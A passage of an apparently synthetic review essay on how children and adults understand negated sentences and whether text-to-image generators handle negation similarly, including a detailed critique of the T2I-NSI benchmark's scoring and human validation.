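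Nordmeyer and Frank suspect that the empty-handed boy was part of the problem, because children preferred to look at a boy who was holding something. A three-year-old may have understood the sentence and still been unable to look away from the apples. When the boy without apples held presents instead, the three- and four-year-olds did better in the end, but they looked at the apples first. They may have had to find the boy with apples in order to rule him out, or they may have needed time to combine "no" with "apples". Simply hearing the word "apples" may also have drawn their eyes to the apples. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

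### Plausible denial

People find negated statements easier to understand when they have some reason to expect the positive to be true. This idea is called plausible denial, after Wason's paper *The contexts of plausible denial* (1965). For example, "The train wasn't late today" is an ordinary remark about a train that is usually late, but if the train is always on time, the listener will wonder why anyone would mention it. Wason showed people eight dots, seven of one colour and one of another. When people's own descriptions had treated the odd dot as an exception, they were faster to judge negated sentences about it.

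Jill de Villiers and Helen Tager-Flusberg adapted this for children in 1975. They laid out a row of toys that were all alike except one, such as seven bottles and a baby doll, and named them aloud. Then they pointed to a toy and asked the child to finish the sentence "This is not a…". If they pointed to the doll, the answer was "bottle", a plausible denial because all the other toys were bottles. If they pointed to a bottle, the answer was "baby doll", which was just as true but implausible, because nobody would have taken the bottle for a doll. *Getting to No* (Reuter, Feiman and Snedeker, 2018) reports that two-year-olds made few errors on the plausible sentences, no more than three- and four-year-olds did. Children made more errors on the implausible ones, often by naming the toy in front of them.

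The odd toy was also easier when it resembled the others, like a horse among cows. Rück et al. (2022) note in *Following negative search instructions* that this resemblance mattered more as children got older. One weakness of the design is that after seeing seven bottles, the children probably had the word "bottle" most on their minds. A child who said "bottle" every time would have got all the plausible sentences right and all the implausible ones wrong without understanding "not".

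The bottles create the expectation by being in the majority. In the apple experiments, the two boys with apples in the opening group were meant to do the same. Nordmeyer and Frank had earlier found that these scenes create a strong expectation in adults, but they concede that the scenes may not have done so in the children. A contrasting character in the sentence itself should also help. In "the girl has shoes and the boy has no shoes", hearing about the girl's shoes makes the listener wonder whether the boy has any, and the denial answers that question.

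Reuter and colleagues used stories to create the expectation. In one, a girl called DW breaks a plate and is about to break another when her mother helps her. The child then sees a broken plate and an unbroken one, hears either "DW broke one of the plates" or "DW didn't break one of the plates", and has to touch the matching picture. The 16 three-year-olds in this experiment scored well above chance on both kinds of sentence. The 28 two-year-olds, aged 29 to 33 months, were at chance on both, and nearly half of them touched the same side of the screen on at least seven of the eight trials.

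A second experiment simplified the task and grouped the stories, with four affirmative ones followed by four negated ones or the reverse. Two-year-olds now succeeded, but only if the affirmative stories came first. Reuter and colleagues think that practice with the affirmative sentences left the children with enough capacity to apply "not" to similar ones. Only 14 two-year-olds heard each order, so the result needs repeating with more children. Still, it suggests that a good context removes most of the difficulty for three-year-olds, but that younger children also struggle with negation itself.

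Expectations can come from events as well as words. Gomes showed children aged four to seven and adults short events that succeeded or failed, and asked them to describe what happened. Both groups used negation much more often for the failures, whether or not they had seen the successful events first. A failed attempt alone seems to raise the expectation of success.

### The cost for adults and two explanations of it

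Adults rarely misunderstand a simple negated sentence, but they often take longer to understand it than an affirmative one. In a 1972 experiment, Clark and Chase had people judge whether a sentence matched a picture, and people took longer to judge "the star isn't above the plus" than "the star is above the plus".

Negation can still be harder for children to process even when only one alternative is possible. In *Negation Processing in Children with ADHD*, Dudschig, Kaup and colleagues (2021) tested 29 children with an average age of about eleven and a half, 12 of whom had ADHD. The children read "now left", "not left", "now right" or "not right" in German and pressed one of two keys, so "not left" could only mean the right-hand key. They took 1,233 milliseconds on average to respond to affirmative instructions and 1,418 to negated ones, and their error rate rose from 3.7% to 6.4%. The delay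 was larger in the children with ADHD. In earlier studies of the same task, healthy adults were also slower and less accurate with negated instructions.

Nordmeyer and Frank (2014), in *A pragmatic account of the processing of negative sentences*, found that adults process a negated sentence faster when the context leads them to expect more strongly that the positive statement is true. But Reuter and colleagues cite other experiments in which adults were slower to process negated sentences than affirmative ones, even when the two were equally informative.

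There are two main accounts of why negated sentences take longer to understand. According to the multi-step account, a person who hears "the door is not open" first represents an open door, then rejects it, and finally represents a closed one. According to the one-step account, the listener can go straight to the closed door, because "not" keeps the representation of an open door from becoming active. Some researchers think listeners normally need several steps but need only one when the context has prepared them for the negation.

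Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan tested this in 2006 by having adults read a sentence and then name the object in a picture that appeared either 750 or 1,500 milliseconds later. After "the door is open", they were faster to name an open door than a closed one at the shorter delay. After "the door is not open", they were faster to name the closed door only at the longer delay. Researchers usually take this as support for the multi-step account, and it does show that the alternative takes time to become available. But if people had pictured an open door first, they should have named the open door faster at 750 milliseconds, and there was no difference.

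Recordings of brain activity also give mixed results. An electrical response called the N400 is stronger when a word doesn't fit what came before. In 1983, Fischler and colleagues found this stronger response to "truck" in both "a robin is a truck" and "a robin is not a truck", although the second sentence is true. It is as if the brain had reacted to "truck" before taking "not" into account. But these are strange things to say about a robin, and Nieuwland and Kuperberg got a different result in 2008 with more natural sentences. "With the proper equipment, scuba diving isn't very dangerous" caused less difficulty than the same sentence about bulletproof vests, which nobody would expect to be dangerous.

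Doyle and colleagues looked for the steps in people's eye movements and reaching. They tested 78 children aged four to five and 30 adults. An experimenter put two toy foods on a table, named both, and introduced a puppet who was shopping. The puppet said something like "the next item is an apple" or "the next item is not an orange", and the participant had to put the right food into a toy cart. The instructions warned that the puppet would sometimes name the item he didn't want.

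Participants chose the wrong food in only 1.6% of trials. The children were slower after negated sentences because they took longer to start reaching. The adults were no slower overall, but they took slightly longer to let go of the food. The eye movements show which of the two foods people looked at first after hearing its name.

| | First look at the named food, affirmative sentence | First look at the named food, negated sentence |
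|---|---|---|
| Children | 64% | 53% |
| Adults | 81% | 38% |

Doyle and colleagues conclude that the multi-step account best describes the children, who often looked at the unwanted food before choosing the other one. But the children looked at the named food somewhat less often after "not", and the adults less than half as often, so the word already had an effect by the first look. If listeners always began by treating "not an orange" like "an orange", the two columns would be the same. The early effect may be partly because "not" comes before the name of the food, giving listeners a moment to prepare. Eye movements are also an imperfect guide to thought, since people can think of an orange without looking at it.

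Other evidence comes from experiments that track a computer mouse while people choose an answer. If people have to reject the negated state first, the mouse should swerve towards the wrong answer more often for negated sentences. Dale and Duran (2011) found signs of these swerves when sentences had no context, but not when the context led people to expect a negation. Huette (2016), in *Putting context into context*, even found larger swerves for affirmative sentences than for negated ones.

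Reuter and colleagues take the children's results with stories as evidence against the multi-step account, because the children processed affirmative and negated sentences equally quickly. But the stories had already mentioned the positive possibility. For example, the narrator said that DW was going to break one of the plates before saying that she didn't break it. The children could have been equally fast because they skipped the step of imagining a second broken plate, or because they had already imagined it a few seconds earlier while listening to the story.

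## People and image generators on the same negations

When two-year-olds in Nordmeyer and Frank's first experiment heard about the boy who had no apples, they looked at the boy who had them. A generator that draws shoes when prompted with "a boy who has no shoes" seems to make the same mistake. To study this resemblance, one group of researchers asked whether a generator scores as well as young children on sentences from the same tests. Another asked whether the negations that are hard for people are also hard for generators.

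### DALL·E against two-year-olds

*A comparative investigation of compositional syntax and semantics in DALL·E* (Murphy, de Villiers and Lucero Morales, 2025) compared DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 with young children. A preprint from March 2024 covered only DALL·E 2. The researchers took sentences from comprehension tests that several hundred children aged two to seven had already taken, used DALL·E 2 to make 20 cartoons for each item, and asked nine adults to judge them.

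DALL·E 2 did not match the children, even the two-year-olds, in any condition. It also failed on negation, "despite an easier contrastive prompt than the children received". The argument is that a generator that fails on the easier version would presumably fail on the children's version too.

This depends on whether a contrast makes negation easier for a generator, as it should for a person. Even without negation, DALL·E 2 was bad at drawing different people with different things, so the wording that helps a child could make the generator's task harder. Its failure may therefore not be mainly about "no".

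GPT-4 rewrites DALL·E 3's prompts, which further complicates the comparison because the children heard the test sentence itself. If DALL·E 3 does better than DALL·E 2 on an item, GPT-4's rewriting may explain part of the improvement.

### What a guess is worth

In most comprehension tests, a child chooses a picture, whereas an image generator has to make one. For example, *Pragmatic Language Skills* describes the Swedish version of *TROG-2*, a widely used grammar test, in which the child sees four pictures, hears a sentence such as "The star is not red", and points to the picture that fits. The test has 20 blocks of four sentences, and a child who gets one sentence wrong fails that block.

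A child who understands nothing and points at random will be right a quarter of the time with four pictures and half the time with two. If a child knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses among *n* pictures on the rest, the expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, so *k* = (*s* − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*). The same score can therefore reflect quite different levels of knowledge, depending on the number of pictures.

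| | Two pictures | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a child who always guesses | 50% | 25% |
| Score of a child who knows half the answers and guesses the rest | 75% | 62.5% |
| Share of answers known by a child who scores 60% | 20% | about 47% |
| Right answers out of ten that a guesser would reach less than 5% of the time | 9 | 6 |
| Probability of guessing four answers in a row | 6.25% | about 0.4% |

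The last row shows why passing a whole block of TROG-2 is much better evidence than getting one sentence right.

The formula assumes that children who don't know the answer choose at random, but with negation they often don't. A child who hears "The star is not red" and misses the "not" will point to the red star whenever the page has one, and will be wrong every time. *A Deficit in Movement-Derived Sentences in German-Speaking Hearing-Impaired Children* treats scores at and below chance alike as signs that a child has not yet acquired the grammar. For negation, I expect the two kinds of score to come from different children. A child at chance may have understood nothing, while a child far below chance has probably understood everything except "not". Partial knowledge can also raise the score. If only two of the four pictures show a star, a child who knows only the word "star" has a 50% chance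 of choosing correctly.

Two-year-olds who understood none of the sentences would still score 25% by guessing among four pictures. An image generator has no pictures to choose from, so one that draws the right picture 20% of the time would score lower than those children. A result like "worse than two-year-olds" is therefore informative about language only if the children scored clearly above chance and stay ahead after a correction for guessing.

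Generators can also be right by chance. How often this happens depends on the prompt, so testers have to measure it by running each prompt without mentioning the negated feature.

If all twenty pictures for an item fail, the generator is doing worse on that item than a child guessing among four pictures, and its true success rate is probably below 14%. A generator that would succeed 25% of the time has only about a 0.3% chance of failing twenty times in a row, assuming the pictures are independent.

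### Giving both sides the same task

Besides allowing guesses, a picture test includes a drawing of the correct answer, which the child only has to recognize. Doyle and colleagues note that the children in their experiment probably had less need to search for an alternative because they had already heard the names of both foods. A generator given "not an orange" has to choose another food and draw it.

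Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics for cases like this. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does with that knowledge in a particular test. Babies know something about gravity but lack the motor control to show it. They drop their toys, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Sometimes a difference remains under a fairer test. Researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language, in case only its vocal tract prevented speech, but Nim still did not learn the grammar.

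Firestone recommends putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a different task that tests the same ability. For negation, the second option would mean asking children to produce a picture.

Pinto and Zuckerman (2018), in *Coloring Book*, came close to this with a digital colouring page. A child hears a sentence such as "The red monkey is being scratched by the blue monkey" and colours the animals to match. The child can colour the page to show the correct reading, the reversed one or an irrelevant one, but never sees these side by side, and can change the colours afterwards. Dutch-speaking children did better on four grammatical constructions when colouring than when choosing among pictures. Children learning Dutch as a second language did worse on vocabulary when colouring, and Pinto and Zuckerman argue that these lower scores are more accurate.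 Choosing among pictures may therefore underestimate children's grammar and overestimate their vocabulary.

This should be easy to adapt to negation. Given an uncoloured star and the sentence "The star is not red", a child who misses the "not" will colour the star red, while one who understands the sentence has to pick another colour. An image generator that can edit pictures could colour the same page.

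Picture-choice tests can underestimate children's grammar because ruling out the wrong pictures is demanding in itself. *The understanding of complex syntax in children with Down syndrome* reports that children taking TROG-2 must remember who did what to rule out the three wrong pictures. Young children consistently did better when they judged whether an animation matched a sentence. The same article notes that the items cannot be made fully equivalent across the two methods, because only picture choice needs wrong pictures.

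The opposite approach is to give models the same task as children. *DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) did this with vision-language models, which score how well a picture and a sentence match. Because the models don't draw anything, a guess is as likely to be right for them as for a child. One of the seven tasks was TROG, with answers from 514 children aged 11 and 12.

Tan and colleagues compared how people and models spread their choices over the four pictures, rather than relying on the number of right answers. If most children who get "The star is not red" wrong choose the red star, a model that spreads its errors evenly is unlike them even when it is right equally often. Their measure, a version of Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They turned each model's matching scores into probabilities with one adjustable setting,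 chosen to make the model's choices as similar to people's as possible.

| Compared with the children on TROG | Divergence (lower is more alike) |
|---|---|
| Another half of the same children | 0.028 |
| BLIP, the closest model | 0.576 |
| CLIP, larger version | 0.692 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 0.732 |
| An untrained model | 0.908 |

The CLIP rows matter most here because many image generators use CLIP's text encoder. CLIP is closer to an untrained model than to the children, even though the test doesn't require it to draw. Some of this gap may come from the test's cartoon style, which is unlike most of CLIP's training pictures. Tan and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on the similarity. The figures cover all of TROG's grammar, so we can't tell from them how CLIP did on the negated sentences.

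Test designers may assume that children would do well instead of testing them. *The BLA Benchmark* (Chen, Fernández and Pezzelle, 2023) tests models on passives, coordination and relative clauses, which other studies had found that preschool children generally master, but three adults who worked on the paper checked its items. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026), 117 people answered items from nine well-known AI benchmarks, and their answers agreed with the official key only 69.7% of the time on average. Those benchmarks covered subjective matters such as irony and moral judgment, so I expect a much smaller gap for "The star is not red". Still, nobody knows what score a good human illustrator would get from judges who rate a generator's cartoons, though mixing some human drawings in with the cartoons would tell us.

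*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that people and algorithms should get the same individual trials wherever possible. Murphy and colleagues departed from this on negation to help the generator, but it would have been useful to test the generator on the children's wording too.

### Which negations are hard

Some negations take people more effort than others, and a generator might have trouble with the same ones. Capuano, Berger and colleagues tested this idea in *Alternative-Space Structure Shapes Negation Resolution in Multimodal Generation*, an abstract for the September 2026 meeting of AMLaP, a conference on language processing.

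The idea comes from research on how people find the alternative to a negated statement. A door that is not closed must be open, but something that is not a dog could be anything else. People don't treat all these possibilities as equally likely. Capuano, Sorg and Kaup (2023), in *Activation levels of plausible alternatives in conversational negation*, cite earlier work in which people found "It's not a dog, it's a wolf" more plausible than "It's not a dog, it's a screwdriver."

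They then tested whether a negation brings such alternatives to mind unprompted. German speakers read a sentence like "There is no apple" or "There is an apple", and a second later decided whether a string of letters was a word. The word could be a plausible alternative ("pear"), a related word that is a poor alternative ("seed"), or an unrelated word ("brush"). If negation makes readers search for alternatives, it should help them more with "pear" than with "seed". With 240 participants, the result pointed in that direction but narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis of the same data found the effect, and a further experiment indicated that it depends on how good the alternative is.

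In the study of image generators, people used a six-point scale to rate how well a picture matched a sentence. Capuano and colleagues preregistered both experiments.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 80 | 99 |
| Generator | Stable Diffusion XL | The image model in ChatGPT 5.2 |
| Contrast | "The shopping basket is not empty" against "The shopping basket does not contain vegetables" | "That is not an onion" against "That is not a chair" |
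| What differed | Whether the predicate has only two values | Whether the noun has one very prominent alternative |

In both experiments, negated sentences got lower ratings than affirmative ones. The drop was smaller for predicates with two values, such as empty and not empty, and for nouns with a prominent alternative. Capuano and colleagues identified these nouns from how people had completed sentences like "This is not an apple, it's…".

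The second experiment is more interesting because negating any of its nouns leaves many logical possibilities, but the nouns differ in how readily one of those possibilities comes to mind. The number of acceptable pictures can't explain the result of the first experiment either, since a basket that is not empty could hold bread, books or vegetables, and a basket without vegetables could hold bread, books or nothing.

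### Why the patterns might match

The results of the first experiment could have simpler explanations. If a generator responds mostly to the nouns in a prompt, it will tend to draw vegetables when the prompt says a basket "does not contain vegetables", whereas "not empty" names no object to add. Full baskets are also common in pictures, so some of the successes with "not empty" may be accidental. Running "a shopping basket" on its own would show how many.

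The measure is also a difference between two ratings, so it can shrink because the negated rating rises or because the affirmative rating falls. Suppose the affirmative pictures get 5.5 and the negated ones 3, a drop of 2.5. If the generator were bad at drawing an empty basket, the affirmative rating might be 4, and the drop would be only 1 even though the negated rating hadn't improved.

The raters are another possible source of the pattern, because they also had to understand the negated sentences. Someone who reads "That is not an onion" and sees garlic may find it a very good match because garlic is what they would have thought of. A lamp under "That is not a chair" is equally correct but may seem arbitrary and get a lower rating. To separate the raters' influence from other sources of the pattern, one could ask other people to name what is in each picture and use the names to work out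 whether the sentence is true.

In the second experiment, a language model may also have rewritten the prompt before the image was generated. If it replaced "not an onion" with "garlic", the pattern would come from how people usually continue "not an onion, but" in the text the model was trained on. That wouldn't be surprising, since the sentence completions reflect the same habits.

Even if none of this explains the result, and generators do have trouble with the same negations as people, that wouldn't show that they process negation in the same way. Ying and colleagues use David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical machinery. A system can be like a human at one level and not at the others, so it can reach human-like judgments through entirely non-human representations.

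Adults who read "not an onion" are typically slower but understand it correctly, while an image generator takes about as long as usual and draws the onion.

A match can still teach us something about people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, stress the difference between mechanisms that are sufficient for a task and those that are necessary. One of their case studies found that feedback may not be necessary for a visual reasoning task that others had thought required it. Similarly, if a generator has no stage at which it first represents the onion and then rejects it, but does better when there is a prominent alternative, then the improvement doesn't require such a stage, though people might still have one. Capuano and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that image generation is a way to produce hypotheses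 about human language.

The same caution applies to the comparison with two-year-olds. On a vocabulary test, Tan and colleagues found that weaker models answered more like younger children and stronger ones more like older children and adults. Any two learners who know few words will tend to miss the rare ones, so this similarity may not reflect a shared course of development. Likewise, we'd expect a child to look at the apples and a model to draw the shoes if each responded to the noun but not the "no", whatever the reason.

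A better test would change something that should affect people and generators in opposite directions. People find a negation easier to understand when the context leads them to expect the positive. If a generator treats the prompt mainly as a list of things to include, the same context should hurt it, because the context mentions the unwanted thing again. One could take "the boy has no shoes", add a sentence about all the other children wearing shoes, and give both versions to children with a colouring page and to a generator. If the children improved and the generator got worse, the resemblance would be superficial. If both improved, it would be much harder to explain the generator's behaviour by the nouns alone.

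## Measuring whether a negated thing disappears

Measuring how often image generators ignore "no", and with which kinds of negation, takes thousands of prompts and software to score the pictures. In November 2026, Gautam and colleagues published T2I-NSI, which is, to their knowledge, the largest test of this sort, with 759,869 pairs of prompts. It is named after "text-to-image" and its main score, the Negation Sensitivity Index. In one pair, the first prompt describes an ambulance on a rural highway, and the second begins "There is not an ambulance on the road".

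### Writing and drawing the pairs

Gautam and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek v3.2 a catalogue of 5,082 objects and asked it to write ten pairs of prompts per object in each of fifteen categories. The categories combine the three forms of negation (antonyms, affixes and separate words) with five kinds of target, which are, in order of increasing complexity, objects, attributes, relations, compositions and nested statements. About 2,400 of the requested pairs failed a format check, and the largest share of these involved affixes.

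The forms overlap despite their different names. The antonym group includes "The tiger is absent from the dense jungle clearing", which means the same as "there is no tiger" and names no alternative. Vatsa and colleagues class "There is no water" with the separate words but group the German *kein* ("no", as in "I have no money") with antonyms.

Drawing every pair would have taken about 1.5 million pictures per generator, so Gautam and colleagues used a balanced sample of 151,997 pairs, or about 10,000 per category. They tested three generators with openly available weights: FLUX.2 (the klein-9B version), Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Each generator drew one picture per prompt, using the same seed for both prompts in a pair.

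They also tested three closed generators, which are available only through a company's service. Cost and usage limits kept these tests small. GPT-Image-1.5 drew 1,200 pairs, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image 717 and Midjourney v7 only 228, all with separate-word negation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prompts for this part. Midjourney has no public programming interface, so the researchers submitted the prompts to its bot on the chat service Discord and scored the first of the four pictures it returned for each prompt.

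The OpenAI and Google models did not let users set the seed, so the two pictures in a pair started from different noise. This makes any single pair less reliable, because the lamp might disappear by chance and not because of the wording. The different noise shouldn't bias an average over hundreds of pairs, since chance is as likely to remove the lamp from one picture as from the other.

### From pictures to scores

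Gautam and colleagues score each picture with three models. CLIP measures how similar the picture is to a phrase. InstructBLIP, a judge model, answers questions about the picture. Grounding DINO, a detector, looks for the thing a phrase describes and marks where it is. Each model gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 for whether something is present, and the researchers take the median of the three.

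Vision-language models also struggle with negation, the subject of *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025). A judge model that misread "no lamp" in a question could therefore mark a correct picture wrong. Gautam and colleagues avoid this by asking only positive questions. For a pair about an unlit lamp, the scoring models rate both pictures for "lit lamp", and a low score is better for the second picture, which should show the lamp unlit. The researchers convert even a convoluted prompt like "no flowers are not vibrant" into the query "all flowers are vibrant".

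The index for a pair is the presence score for the positive prompt (*a*) minus the presence score for the negated prompt (*b*):

index = *a* − *b*

The score would be 1 if the thing were certainly there when the prompt asked for it and certainly gone when the prompt excluded it. It is 0 if the negation makes no difference, and negative if the thing is more visible when the prompt excludes it. If a prompt negates several things, *a* and *b* are averages over them.

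A generator could get a good index by drawing an empty room whenever a prompt contains "without". To penalize this, a second score called NegAlign includes preservation (*p*), which measures how well the picture keeps the things that should stay. Preservation counts only things that the generator clearly drew for the positive prompt, so a desk missing from both pictures doesn't lower the score.

NegAlign = ½ × (*a* + 1 − *b*) × *p*

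Suppose the prompts are "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp". The lamp scores 0.80 in the first picture and 0.62 in the second, and the desk scores 0.9 in the second. The index is 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18, and NegAlign is ½ × (0.80 + (1 − 0.62)) × 0.9 = 0.531.

The score of 0.531 is barely better than that of a generator that ignores the negation entirely. The formula equals ½ × (1 + index) × *p*, so such a generator would still get 0.45 if it kept the desk at *p* = 0.9. NegAlign therefore mostly reflects preservation when the index is small.

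Each pair also gets a label based on whether its two presence scores are high (at least 0.7), low (at most 0.3) or in between.

| Label | Positive prompt | Negated prompt | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | high | low | The negation worked |
| Always present | high | high | The negation had no visible effect |
| Partly suppressed | high | in between | The thing is fainter but not gone |
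| Always absent | low | low | The generator can't draw the thing |
| Inverse | low | high | The thing appears only when the prompt negates it |
| Weakly rendered | below 0.7 | any score that fits no other label | The thing was never clearly there |

The desk pair counts as partly suppressed, because 0.80 is high and 0.62 is in between.

Gautam and colleagues calculate a single number for each generator by averaging the index over all pairs whose positive score is at least 0.3, giving slightly less weight to pairs on which the three scoring models differ widely.

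### Six generators

All six generators scored close to zero on a scale that runs up to 1.

| Generator | Index | Success | Always present | Partly suppressed | Weakly rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 0.038 | 0.29% | 15.5% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 | 0.06% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 74.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.020 | 0.03% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 73.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 | 1.58% | 11.4% | 24.8% | 62.2% |
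| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 0.090 | 1.95% | 7.7% | 19.0% | 71.4% |
| Midjourney v7 (separate words only) | 0.027 | 0% | 19.3% | 13.2% | 67.5% |

The remaining two labels are rare. No generator had more than 0.31% of its pairs labelled "always absent", and the scoring software labelled only 5 of roughly 456,000 open-model pairs "inverse".

The differences between generators are more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because the same three models scored every generator. In the table, though, the closed generators drew prompt pairs written by Claude and the open ones drew pairs written by DeepSeek. Gautam and colleagues therefore had the open generators draw the 1,200 Claude pairs as well. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the open generators averaged 0.027, a gap of 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.075). Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image had a similar lead on its 717 pairs.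 Midjourney v7, also a commercial product, was indistinguishable from the open generators.

The OpenAI and Google models may do better because their image models are better at using the word "no", or because a language model reworded the prompts before they reached the image model, as GPT-4 did for DALL·E 3. Outsiders can't easily rule out the second explanation.

All three companies had newer versions available by the time the results came out. OpenAI announced a new model on November 4 in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Google was moving its picture app to a later model, according to Gangwar's *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026), and Midjourney had reached version 8.2, according to AlternativeTo's *Midjourney v8.2 boosts image creativity, personalization and project organization* (2026). The scores in the table may therefore understate what current products can do.

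Gautam and colleagues also used CLIP to compare the two pictures in each pair. The average similarity was 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 means identical, and they take this as a sign that the negated thing usually stayed. This is weak evidence, since removing one lamp from a furnished room leaves most of the picture unchanged.

### Why most pairs get no clear label

The most common label for every generator is "weakly rendered", which covers 72 to 74% of pairs for the open models. The scoring probably accounts for most of this, since it is hard to believe that a 2026 generator like FLUX.2 fails to draw a recognizable fish tank with a cover, or a tree on a plain, nearly three quarters of the time when someone plainly asks for it.

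Eighty per cent of CLIP's scores fall between 0.58 and 0.63, whatever the picture shows. CLIP is known to score within a narrow range. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) generally saw raw similarities between about 0 and 0.4, although the theoretical range is −1 to 1. If Gautam and colleagues rescaled that theoretical range to run from 0 to 1, raw similarities of 0.16 to 0.26 would become 0.58 to 0.63, and even a picture unrelated to the phrase would score about 0.5.

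Because CLIP's score is constant at about 0.6, the median of the three scores is high only when InstructBLIP and the detector both give the thing a high score, and low only when both give it a low one. If one scores above 0.6 and the other below, the median is CLIP's 0.6, which is neither high nor low. All three open generators scored between 0.62 and 0.65 on the prompt for the covered fish tank, which put it in the "weakly rendered" group.

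The same arithmetic makes successes rare. Suppose the lamp really is gone from the second picture of the desk. InstructBLIP's score falls from 0.95 to 0.05, but the detector's stays at 0.80 and CLIP's at 0.62. The median therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.62, as in the worked example, and the software records the lamp as "partly suppressed" with an index of 0.18.

These numbers are invented, but the real ones have the same pattern. Between the positive and the negated picture, InstructBLIP's score fell by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, while CLIP's changed by at most 0.004 and the detector's by at most 0.011. The average index among partly suppressed pairs was 0.17 to 0.19. Some of these pictures surely contain a half-hidden lamp, or lack only one of two excluded objects. Others may contain no lamp at all, and InstructBLIP may have been wrong about some of them.

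The weakly rendered pairs have an average index of only 0.004 to 0.017, and they lower the overall index considerably because they make up nearly three quarters of the total. Leaving them out would raise FLUX.2's index from 0.038 to roughly 0.09 to 0.12, ignoring the weights, which is still a poor result. The filter meant to remove things the generator couldn't draw excludes almost none of these pairs, because a positive score of just 0.3 is enough to pass, and 99.4% of all pairs do.

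So an index of 0.038 doesn't mean that FLUX.2 obeys 3.8% of negations. Even a perfect generator might not score near 1 with these scoring models. Scoring pairs of real photographs, one with the negated thing and one without, would show how high the index can go in practice. Gautam and colleagues recommend putting the three scoring models' scores on a common scale and using human judgments to help set the cutoffs.

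The results also depend heavily on the cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.3. Across the twelve combinations of cutoffs that Gautam and colleagues tried, the share of pairs that were either weakly rendered or partly suppressed ranged from 10% to 97%. Other choices had much less effect. Generating images for 1,000 of the pairs with four seeds instead of one left the overall index unchanged, and 93 to 94% of the labels stayed the same.

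The rarity of inversion is also weak evidence that generators seldom invert negations, because an inverse label requires a positive-prompt score of 0.3 or less, and only about 0.6% of pairs scored that low. Swapping the two pictures in every successful pair turned all of them into inversions, so the label can be assigned. But a generator that inverted negations less clearly would rarely receive it. Using no cutoff for presence, Gautam and colleagues found that the thing scored over 0.10 higher under negation in 4 to 8% of pairs. Some of that is presumably noise in the scoring or the pictures.

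### What people saw in the same pictures

Gautam and colleagues asked nine people to check 420 of the pairs. The annotators judged a representative sample of 300 for both FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, giving 600 pairs of pictures. The other 120 were examples of rare labels. Three annotators rated each picture. They saw the picture and a positive phrase such as "lit lamp" but not the prompt, so they couldn't be lenient towards a generator that had nearly followed it.

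The human check provides better evidence on inversion than the software does. People found inversion in 3 of the 600 pairs, or 0.5% (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.5%), so these generators very rarely do the opposite of what "no" means.

People also found that negated things tend to stay, seeing the target in 87.3% of the negated pictures, against 85.3% for the software. This close match is weaker evidence of the software's accuracy than it looks, because both figures appear to count a thing as visible if its presence score is at least 0.5, a cutoff that Gautam and colleagues chose after looking at the data. At that cutoff, the software also counts a thing as visible whenever the median score is CLIP's 0.6. The human figure is more reliable, and it is still high. However, things that belong in a scene, like the pyramids at Abusir, might have appeared without being mentioned, and the benchmark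 has no third prompt that leaves out the target to measure how often this happens.

People and software agreed on the labels in only 42% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance agreement. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* defines it as (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if both assigned labels at their usual rates without regard to the picture. Here kappa was 0.09, which implies that *e* was about 36%, only slightly below the observed 42%.

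Its mistakes went in two directions.

| Share of the 600 pairs | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Thing clearly absent from the negated picture | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Success | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Inverse | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The annotators found success about twelve times as often as the software did, but they also found complete failure far more often. They labelled 359 of the 600 pairs "always present", and the software had put 283 of these in its two middle groups, partly suppressed and weakly rendered. They also rated the negated things as more visible on average (0.78 against the software's 0.62). The middle groups therefore contain many complete failures and some clear successes, so the results are more split between success and failure than the software's labels suggest.

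Agreement among the human annotators was limited, mainly because one group of three applied the rating scale inconsistently. Leaving that group out raised the correlation between the human and automatic indices on the representative pairs only from 0.27 to 0.31, so most of the mismatch has another cause. On the 120 rarer examples, which include more extreme cases, the correlation was 0.69. The software evidently distinguishes dramatic successes from dramatic failures but is poor at ranking the ordinary pairs in between. Nobody rated pictures from the closed generators, so it is unknown whether the software underestimates their successes by a similar factor.

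*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller test in which people judged pictures made from 25 to 30 difficult prompts written for each of 27 kinds of failure. On negation, 25% of pictures from an older FLUX model and 46% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were correct. With so few prompts, the true rates could easily be ten or fifteen points higher or lower. The standard was also easier to meet because it allowed accidental successes. Still, both figures are many times higher than the success rates of 0.29% and 0.03% that software measured in T2I-NSI. Gautam and colleagues warn against reading those rates as what a person would see.

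### Which negations are hardest

All three open generators did best on antonyms, and all three did worst on relations.

| Index | FLUX.2 | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms ("dirty") | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.030 |
| Affixes ("unlit") | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
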